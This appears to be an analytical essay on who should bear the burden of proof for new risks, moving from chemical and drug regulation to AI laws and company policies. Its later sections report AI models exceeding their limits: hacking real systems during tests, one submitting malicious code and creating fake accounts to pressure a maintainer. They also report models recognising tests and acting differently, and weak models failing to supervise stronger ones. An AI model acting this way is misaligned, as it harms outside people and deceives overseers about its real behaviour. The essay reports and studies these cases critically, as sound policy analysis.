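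Sachs also points out that governments already impose such defaults without being paralysed. All fifty American states prohibit practising medicine without a licence, even though this leaves some places short of doctors. Legislators can make exceptions where a restriction would be dangerous. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, generally prohibits DDT but lets countries register to use it against mosquitoes that carry malaria.

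Full cost-benefit analysis can cause paralysis too. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because the agency had not worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures. By 2011 the EPA had restricted only five chemicals under the relevant section of the 1976 Act. The court had a point about asbestos, since some of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer. But if regulators have to complete such an analysis for every chemical, most chemicals will remain unrestricted by default. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) illustrates the backlog with PFAS, or "forever chemicals". In spring 2024 the American government set drinking water standards for six of the roughly 15,000 PFAS.

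Sunstein is right that a regulator can't choose between nuclear power and coal by following a general instruction to be cautious. His objection is weaker against a rule about who has to produce evidence. If the law keeps a pesticide off the market until its maker has tested it, everyone knows what to do in the meantime. That default may still be wrong, and legislators have to judge whether it does more good than harm for pesticides as a class.

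### Five grounds for placing the burden

People have offered several reasons for putting the burden of proof on one side or the other, and these reasons don't always favor the same side.

Sachs thinks a company that profits from exposing the public to a risk should have to justify doing so. The profit is a good reason to make the company pay for research, since it can add the cost to its prices. But the profit isn't evidence of how likely the harm is, and customers benefit too. If a drug for a rare disease will never earn much, making its developer pay for every trial may mean that nobody develops it.

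The burden of proof can be placed on whoever can produce the evidence most cheaply. This is often the manufacturer, which knows what is in its product and can test it before anyone else has a sample. This ground is more useful than placing the burden on whoever profits, because it leads to better evidence. But it sometimes puts the burden on someone else. Governments, for example, could monitor the ozone layer better than any single maker of spray cans could. Because a manufacturer has a stake in the results, it may also be better for the company to pay for the tests and somebody else to run them.

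If only one of the possible mistakes is permanent, whoever wants to risk it should have to make the case, because waiting leaves both choices open. But restrictions can also do permanent harm. A patient who dies while regulators review a drug cannot benefit from its approval, and a small company that runs out of money during a long review may never return.

There is a strong case for demanding more evidence before exposing people who cannot refuse. A skydiver chooses the risk and enjoys the jump, but a child who breathes lead from passing cars has not agreed to the exposure and may never learn what caused the injury or whom to sue. Adding up costs and benefits can hide this problem, because a dollar of profit for one person offsets a dollar of illness in another. Page acknowledged that a complete definition of unreasonable risk would also have to consider fairness.

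Richard Whately's ground for choosing a default, that something is already normal, is the weakest of the five. Long use is evidence of safety only if someone has looked for harm and could have found it. The 1976 Act exempted more than 60,000 existing chemicals from the review it introduced for new ones, and Sachs says this had "no basis in toxicology". People who rely on a product lose more when it disappears, but C already includes that loss, so a separate presumption in the product's favor counts it twice.

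The second ground is the best guide to who should produce the evidence, and the third and fourth to what to do in the meantime. A regulator can act on all of them by making the manufacturer pay for independent tests and restricting only the exposures that are irreversible or involuntary.

### Making the default conditional

People who disagree about how likely a harm is may still agree on what would change their minds. A conditional default, such as the one the 1975 task force recommended for CFCs, relies on that agreement. It needs a test, a date for applying it and an independent judge of the result.

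A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. In the pesticide example, a test that missed four out of five real harms was not worth waiting for. Both sides should also agree beforehand which results would count, because otherwise either side can dismiss an unwelcome result as inconclusive. Neither Peter Barton Hutt's demand for proof of "no possibility whatever" of harm nor Robert Kehoe's promise to stop if someone showed "an actual hazard" would meet this requirement.

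A deadline stops the side that the default favours from stalling. The law must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. Before 1962, a new American drug was approved automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration objected in time, so an overworked agency could approve a drug by doing nothing. Congress then required the agency to approve each new drug explicitly. European law sets a "sunset date" for some of the most hazardous chemicals, after which companies may not sell or use them without authorisation. In each case, the rule for a missed deadline determines who suffers from delay, and so who has a reason to finish the research.

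Whoever judges the evidence should have no stake in the result and enough money and expertise to check the evidence. Sachs notes that supporters of precaution have often failed to say who this "decider" should be. A government agency is the obvious choice, but it may depend on the industry for its information or revenue. Sachs cites the lax supervision of offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 as a warning that an official review can be little more than a formality.

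Temporary permission can also raise the cost of a later restriction. While scientists carry out the test, companies build factories, customers come to depend on the product and rival products disappear. By the time the result arrives, that cost may have doubled, and evidence that would have justified a restriction at the beginning may no longer be enough. Regulators can limit this by capping sales during the test or requiring companies to keep a substitute available. They can also set the threshold for restriction in advance, based on the cost of stopping before anyone relies on the product.

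## Who should have to prove what about AI risk?

People disagree about what the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is, whereas a regulator choosing a default for a new solvent knows roughly how it might harm people. Some worry that criminals will use AI to break into computers or make biological weapons. Others worry that AI systems will escape human control and kill everyone. A third group thinks these fears distract from discrimination, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. A burden of proof that seems fair for one of these hazards may be impossible to meet for another.

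### The worse the harm, the lower the bar

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote his 2023 essay after *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. His principle is that the worse a failure could be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who warns of a catastrophe therefore has to show only that it is credible, while someone who dismisses the warning has to show that it is extremely unlikely. Price thought the leading researchers who had raised the alarm had shown that the risk was credible, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have shown that it was extremely unlikely.

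Price suggested the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Adrian Kent, who objected to 120 expected deaths from a collider, would presumably find that too high. Price didn't say whether the limit applied to one AI system, one year or the whole technology.

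His principle is sound, but it determines only whether a risk deserves attention. The case for restricting AI also depends on whether the restriction would work and what its downsides would be.

In *Shifting the burden of proof*, Akash Wasil, who writes about AI policy, argues that developers should have to show that a model (a trained AI system) is safe, and that a government body should review their evidence, as happens with new drugs. This is a stronger rule than letting testers look for dangerous abilities before a model's release, after which people tend to assume that the model is safe if the testers found none.

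Wasil argues that developers should have to show that their AI is safe, because a mistake could destroy humanity, while excessive caution would only delay the benefits of safe AI by years or decades. Tests may also miss dangers, especially if a model's behaviour conceals them. Finally, developers have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside testers do. This last reason is the most persuasive, because it holds even if catastrophe is very unlikely.

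### Starting from catastrophe

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reverse the usual starting point. They begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it. Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher, notes in a reply that this moves the burden of proof to people who are confident that humanity will survive. There are four ways to survive:

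1. Researchers never manage to build AI that is powerful enough.
2. People stop the dangerous research, perhaps after a serious accident.
3. Powerful AI systems have goals that are compatible with human survival.
4. People can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals are not.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. If each has only a 10 percent chance of failing, the probability is 1 in 10,000. Price's limit of 1 in 10 million would require each to have less than a 2 percent chance of failing.

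Starting from the assumption of catastrophe is a good way to find out what an optimist is assuming. But that assumption is no more a finding than Fisher's assumption that Muriel Bristol was guessing about her tea. Anyone who overlooks a fifth way to survive will overstate the risk, and someone who starts from survival makes the opposite mistake by missing a route to disaster.

Vredenburgh points out that harm could also build up gradually, as it does before a financial crisis, while many institutions come to depend on connected AI systems. This is a problem for any precautionary rule, because what the rule allows depends on whether regulators assess each release separately or all releases together. If each new model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, regulators might reasonably approve every one, yet a thousand releases would carry a risk of about 1 percent.

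The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, avoids some of these difficulties by covering only AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

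The statement proposes that superintelligence be presumed hazardous and gives a condition for lifting that presumption, but it sets no test or deadline and doesn't specify who would judge when scientists agree. The biologists' 1974 letter was also vague about the evidence required, but its signers planned to meet within months to decide what to do next. Without a similar plan, a ban on superintelligence could last indefinitely.

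### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and organisations take time to change how they work. In August 2024, for example, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of all working hours. If AI spreads slowly, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes.

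Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could help settle the question. Astronomers faced a similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a dangerous system to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

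Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who can build powerful AI could make other dangers worse. It would give a few companies more power, leave many products with the same flaws, and deny useful tools to people defending computer networks. Wasil's estimate of the harm from excessive caution omits these effects. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by improving computer security and screening orders for dangerous biological materials.

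*AI is not normal technology* replies that gradual early effects would not mean AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. Leaded petrol shows that slow adoption does not guarantee correction. The argument from freedom applies to both sides, since the public has not agreed to bear the risks of AI. Resilience is a good policy for harms that people can recover from, but not for one that would kill everyone.

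Much of the disagreement is about whether clear warnings will arrive first and whether people will still be able to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor know that some models have behaved deceptively, but they consider this an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch deception.

Recent evidence counts against assuming that detection will keep pace. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of advanced models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected. These results don't show that a catastrophe is coming.

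### Can anyone estimate the probability?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers have a theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of AI risk have no similar events or adequate theory to draw on, so they have to rely on judgment.

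Estimates of AI risk differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events, was 0.38 percent, and few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

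Those records do not show whose forecasts about extinction to trust. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second does too but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

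This is a strong objection to treating any of the figures as a measurement, but a weaker argument against restrictions, because the same ignorance applies to the claim that AI is safe. One reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They had put the burden of evidence on people who want to limit freedom in a footnote. This position is close to Richard Whately's rule that every restriction is an evil its defenders must justify, and it needs its own defence when the activity may endanger other people.

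The uncertainty also matters more for some decisions than others. Even a 0.38 percent risk to 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, so anyone who took the superforecasters seriously would support cheap measures that clearly reduced the risk. The decision on whether to ban the most advanced research could depend on whether the risk is 0.38 percent or 12 percent, and nobody has a good estimate of the ban's cost either. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader sensibly suggested that these policies should also help if the risk is high.

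### Would a demand for proof amount to a ban?

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI model will never cause a disaster. Wasil concedes that nobody yet knows concretely what would show beyond reasonable doubt that a model is safe, but suggests one possibility, which is that developers fully or nearly fully understand how the model makes its decisions. Developers are far from being able to do that, so this standard would currently prohibit every powerful model. Wasil accepts that people should err on the side of caution until developers can meet the burden of proof.

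A lower standard could avoid this result, as the limit on how many weakened bacteria could survive did for gene splicing. Regulators could similarly ask a developer to show that experts cannot easily get past a model's safeguards against hacking. But there is no agreed test of this kind for loss of control, so a strict burden of proof would still stop the work.

The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a drug trial tests one treatment for a particular condition, while people use the same AI model for many different purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which might be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. The model often can't distinguish the two, so its developer can't guarantee that every use will be harmless.

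*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) answers part of this objection by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce evidence. The paper's 15 proposals include requiring developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

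They give reasons not to wait for the evidence to appear by itself. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Lawyers also warn companies that written records of a danger may be used against them in court, which discourages engineers from writing them.

A run of successes can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. According to Price, managers put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000 per launch and engineers at about 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, *Challenger* had a 91 percent chance of completing nine flights, so its record was almost no evidence for the managers' figure.

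Critics may object that such rules are burdensome and will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded legislators to pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two sides disagree mainly about substantive limits.

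Process rules do not settle what should happen while evidence is being gathered. In 1926 the government's committee on leaded petrol asked for more public research too, but the fuel went back on sale and the research did not continue. A process rule would be more useful if legislators also said in advance which findings would lead to a restriction.

### Does the AI industry gain from talk of extinction?

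In 1953 American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies have done the opposite. Kayser-Bril says their executives stress possible future catastrophes to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes now. By giving such warnings, the executives also suggest that only their companies can control what they have made. None of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused.

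Those executives' failure to pause is a good reason to doubt their sincerity. The rest of the argument relies mostly on timing. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken Europe's AI law. The warnings may have influenced her, but she could have had other reasons.

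Parts of the industry have also used the tobacco companies' argument about AI, so companies can evidently benefit from either argument. Casper and colleagues quote a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in 2024 that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understood how much risk AI added. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

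A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs because it could sell the substitutes, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that criticism of talk about existential risk has received much more media coverage than academic scrutiny. Price answers the charge that such talk distracts from present risks by arguing that governments can deal with present and future risks together, and that decisions about one may affect the other.

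Kayser-Bril's argument is more convincing as a warning about remedies. If a company's product might end civilisation, outsiders have more reason to supervise it and less reason to accept its promises.

### How far do the earlier cases carry over?

AI most resembles leaded petrol in its timing, since millions of people were using each before anyone had settled the dispute over its risks. Restricting AI now would take something away from its users, as restricting leaded petrol in 1925 would have taken fuel from drivers. But doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, whereas nobody has comparable experience of losing control of AI.

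Developers also hold much of the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the research organisation METR assess part of a report by Anthropic, a leading AI company, on the risks of its models. They say that they relied solely on the company's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. They also say that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. The arrangement still resembles the one under which the Bureau of Mines had to submit its papers on leaded petrol to Ethyl for approval.

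However, Anthropic has published evidence against its own products, which makes it a poor match for Ethyl. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An early search of about 141,000 test records found three of them. The company found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, in records that the first search had missed. Outsiders could not have found it without the company's records.

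The collider debate is a less useful precedent for AI. Physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic rays hitting the Moon as evidence of safety, but there is no natural record of machines more intelligent than people. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably object that these comparisons provide no evidence about whether people could build such machines or lose control of them.

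In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of an extremely powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton and modeled it on his disputed estimate of the chance of igniting the atmosphere. To study the risk of losing control, they had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, the supervisor looked for sabotage hidden in computer code, and in another it judged a debate.

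They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger model had a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A player with that advantage would expect to score about 10 points in 11 games. They estimated that supervision would succeed about 52 percent of the time in the debate game, but less than 14 percent of the time in each of the others. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90 percent.

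The games are useful evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between an AI and its supervisor grows. They are a poor basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe, because the estimate depends on which game real supervision resembles and how large a gap developers allow. Physicists at Los Alamos made a deliberately cautious calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but nobody knows how to make one for AI. Asking companies for a Compton constant could still force them to state their assumptions, but nobody should treat the result as an upper limit on the risk.

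Calls for an "AI Asilomar" appeal to the biologists' example. AI researchers already met at the same conference centre in January 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, including that people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. But the meeting did not lead to a pause, and companies ignored the request for one in 2023. The biologists had no products to sell and depended largely on one public funder, while AI companies compete for customers and investors.

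The biologists could also resume work because they had a credible way to contain it. Containment has failed in several tests of AI. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

UK AISI deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

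### When a model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike lead or a virus, may behave differently when it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96 percent of cases. If a dangerous model did this as often, and behaved well whenever it did, a single test would have at most a 4 percent chance of exposing it. That is about as low as the chance of detecting a real difference in the trial of treatments for bleeding that Altman and Bland criticised.

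Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. In Anthropic's audit, awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 43 percent of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

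The possibility that models may recognise tests has already made good results harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models were better trained or had recognised the test.

A developer can also dispute a bad result by saying that the model thought nobody was real. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when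 the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary could do the same outside a test.

### One default for several hazards

The evidence for the different hazards was very uneven by late 2026:

| Hazard | Evidence | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Models have broken into real systems during tests | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
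| Models exceeding their instructions | Several cases in tests, including attempts to deceive people | How often this would happen in ordinary use |
| Biological weapons | AI may make some information easier to obtain | Whether practical obstacles would still stop most attackers |
| Permanent loss of human control | No cases, but theoretical arguments and possible early signs | Whether it could happen, and how likely it is |

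Critics have met any reasonable burden of showing that AI can hack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They still oppose strict limits on releasing models because they estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones, so limits would soon lose their effect. But they agree that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. The dispute is now about how large the benefits and drawbacks of a delay would be, and regulators can reasonably ask developers to show that their safeguards work.

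Requiring critics to prove that humans could permanently lose control of AI would mean waiting for a disaster that might be irreversible, but requiring developers to disprove it would currently stop the most advanced research. It is better to require developers to produce evidence under independent supervision, and to agree in advance which results would stop them from building more powerful systems. People who think the risk is already high will consider this too weak, and they may be right if tests cannot reveal the danger in time.

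A single default for "AI risk" hides these differences. There is direct evidence of hacking but not of permanent loss of control, so it is wrong to say that AI risk has no direct evidence, and also wrong to cite a break-in as proof that AI will take over. The hazards are still connected, since a system would probably need to be good at hacking to escape human control. The incident with Mythos 5 is evidence that a model can have that skill and also disregard the limits of its task, but not that Mythos 5 was trying to escape.

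## Which default do AI laws and AI companies apply?

Rules about AI differ in what a developer may do with a new model when nobody has proved it either safe or dangerous. There are three possibilities:

1. The developer may release the model.
2. The developer may release it only with safeguards, unless it can rule out the danger.
3. The developer must wait until it has shown that the model is safe.

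American laws mostly let AI developers go ahead, while European law requires safeguards for the largest models. New medicines normally have to be proven safe before they are released. A similar requirement for the most advanced AI models exists mainly in proposals, partly because nobody knows how to prove that such a model is safe.

### What a safety case would have to show

A developer could try to supply that proof in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that CERN made for its collider. It starts with a specific claim, such as that a model will not help amateurs make a biological weapon. The developer divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they support the main claim. Reviewers can then look for the weakest step.

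For AI, the main claim usually rests on one or more of three arguments: the model cannot cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model would not attempt it. The first is the easiest to show. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a case that a model will not commit catastrophic sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

That argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

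The developer must then show that its safeguards would work or that the model would not attempt the harm, but tests can provide only limited evidence. A developer would need about 3 million tests without a single sabotage attempt to be 95 percent confident, from tests alone, that a model attempts sabotage in fewer than one in a million tasks. Even then, a billion tasks in ordinary use could include up to 1,000 attempts. The tests would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both, but recent models often detect signs that they are being tested.

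Anthropic's policy raises a further difficulty, which is that AI systems may be able to manipulate the evidence in a safety case once they do much of the research behind it. No developer can reliably rule this out, so none can yet write a complete safety case showing that it would keep control of a very capable model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used safety cases for partial or specific risks. It also questions whether the method suits AI at all. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems whose dangers they understood, and a well-organised argument about the known dangers of AI may create a false sense of safety about the unknown ones. That is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a weaker reason not to ask for one, since a written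 argument at least lets outsiders see which steps lack evidence.

### What the laws require

This table sorts the main American and European rules as they stood in December 2026, along with one bill that failed:

| Rule | What happens if nobody proves anything |
|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Release goes ahead, after up to 30 days of government access if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 | Release goes ahead, but large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks |
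| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Release goes ahead with testing and safeguards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Sale waits for an assessment, but only from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Release would have gone ahead with safeguards |

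In the federal order he signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that the government instead asks developers for 30 days' early access to their most capable models, and uses a classified benchmark to determine which models the order covers. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

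Ten days later, the government restricted two models anyway, with an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

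The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. For eighteen days, the government had presumed that the models were hazardous without publishing a test that could show otherwise, so Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would be enough.

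The government finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covered and who had access to it. "De facto" seems fair, because developers can legally refuse to take part but have seen the government take a competitor's product off the market almost overnight.

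California came closer to a formal restriction in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to assess these models and put safeguards in place before releasing them, and could not have released any that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote the bill's purpose as reducing the danger from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

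The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act also used the phrase "unreasonable risk", which left the government to prove that a chemical was dangerous. SB 1047 would have had a similar weakness, because the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them. It also classifies a model's deception as a critical safety incident if the deception undermines the developer's controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But California sets no limit on that risk, so what a company must do depends partly on what it promises. If it promises to withhold a model until it has a safety case, the law can hold it to that promise.

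The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with requirements like California's. Both states started with a proposal to restrict dangerous releases and ended up with a law that requires disclosure and incident reports.

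Courts can also penalise developers, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal weight, because American courts judge companies by what a reasonable company would do, not just by what most companies do. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of this standard, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. The threat of lawsuits may encourage precautions, but no company could compensate the victims of the worst catastrophes.

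### Europe's presumption and its postponement

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer can present evidence that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. Unless that evidence is accepted, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

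Computation thresholds are a workable way to place the burden of proof, because developers can count computing operations before anyone knows what a model can do, but they are crude. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes such thresholds as an initial filter that needs regular revision, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

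The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, goes further. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities. They must also give their reasons for releasing a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier draft, which called on developers to state the conditions under which development and deployment "will not proceed". A developer who follows the code must therefore conclude that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it, but mostly chooses what counts as acceptable.

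The Act is stricter about high-risk uses, such as software that evaluates job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements, although in most cases the provider can do the assessment itself. These duties were to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

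The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for not demanding proof of safety yet, but most of these systems can meanwhile be sold without it, so the default for them is temporarily a presumption of safety.

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal does not yet assign a burden of proof, since "independent checks" could mean anything from an optional audit to official approval before release.

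Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which government safety institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The institutes could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. Other proposals they review would set thresholds as low as 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

### What companies do when they cannot tell

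Companies also have to choose a default. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company could not rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it added filters against such requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

This followed from the wording of Anthropic's rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, the company had also required "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough from its danger thresholds, so doubt counted against the model. The precaution also cost Anthropic fairly little, since it could still sell Opus 4.

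Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models will not lead to specified catastrophes, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow it if others do not. The company commits itself to delaying development in two main situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
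- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. It still has to publish its evidence and explain why the benefits justify the risks, but the lack of a strong safety argument does not automatically stop it.

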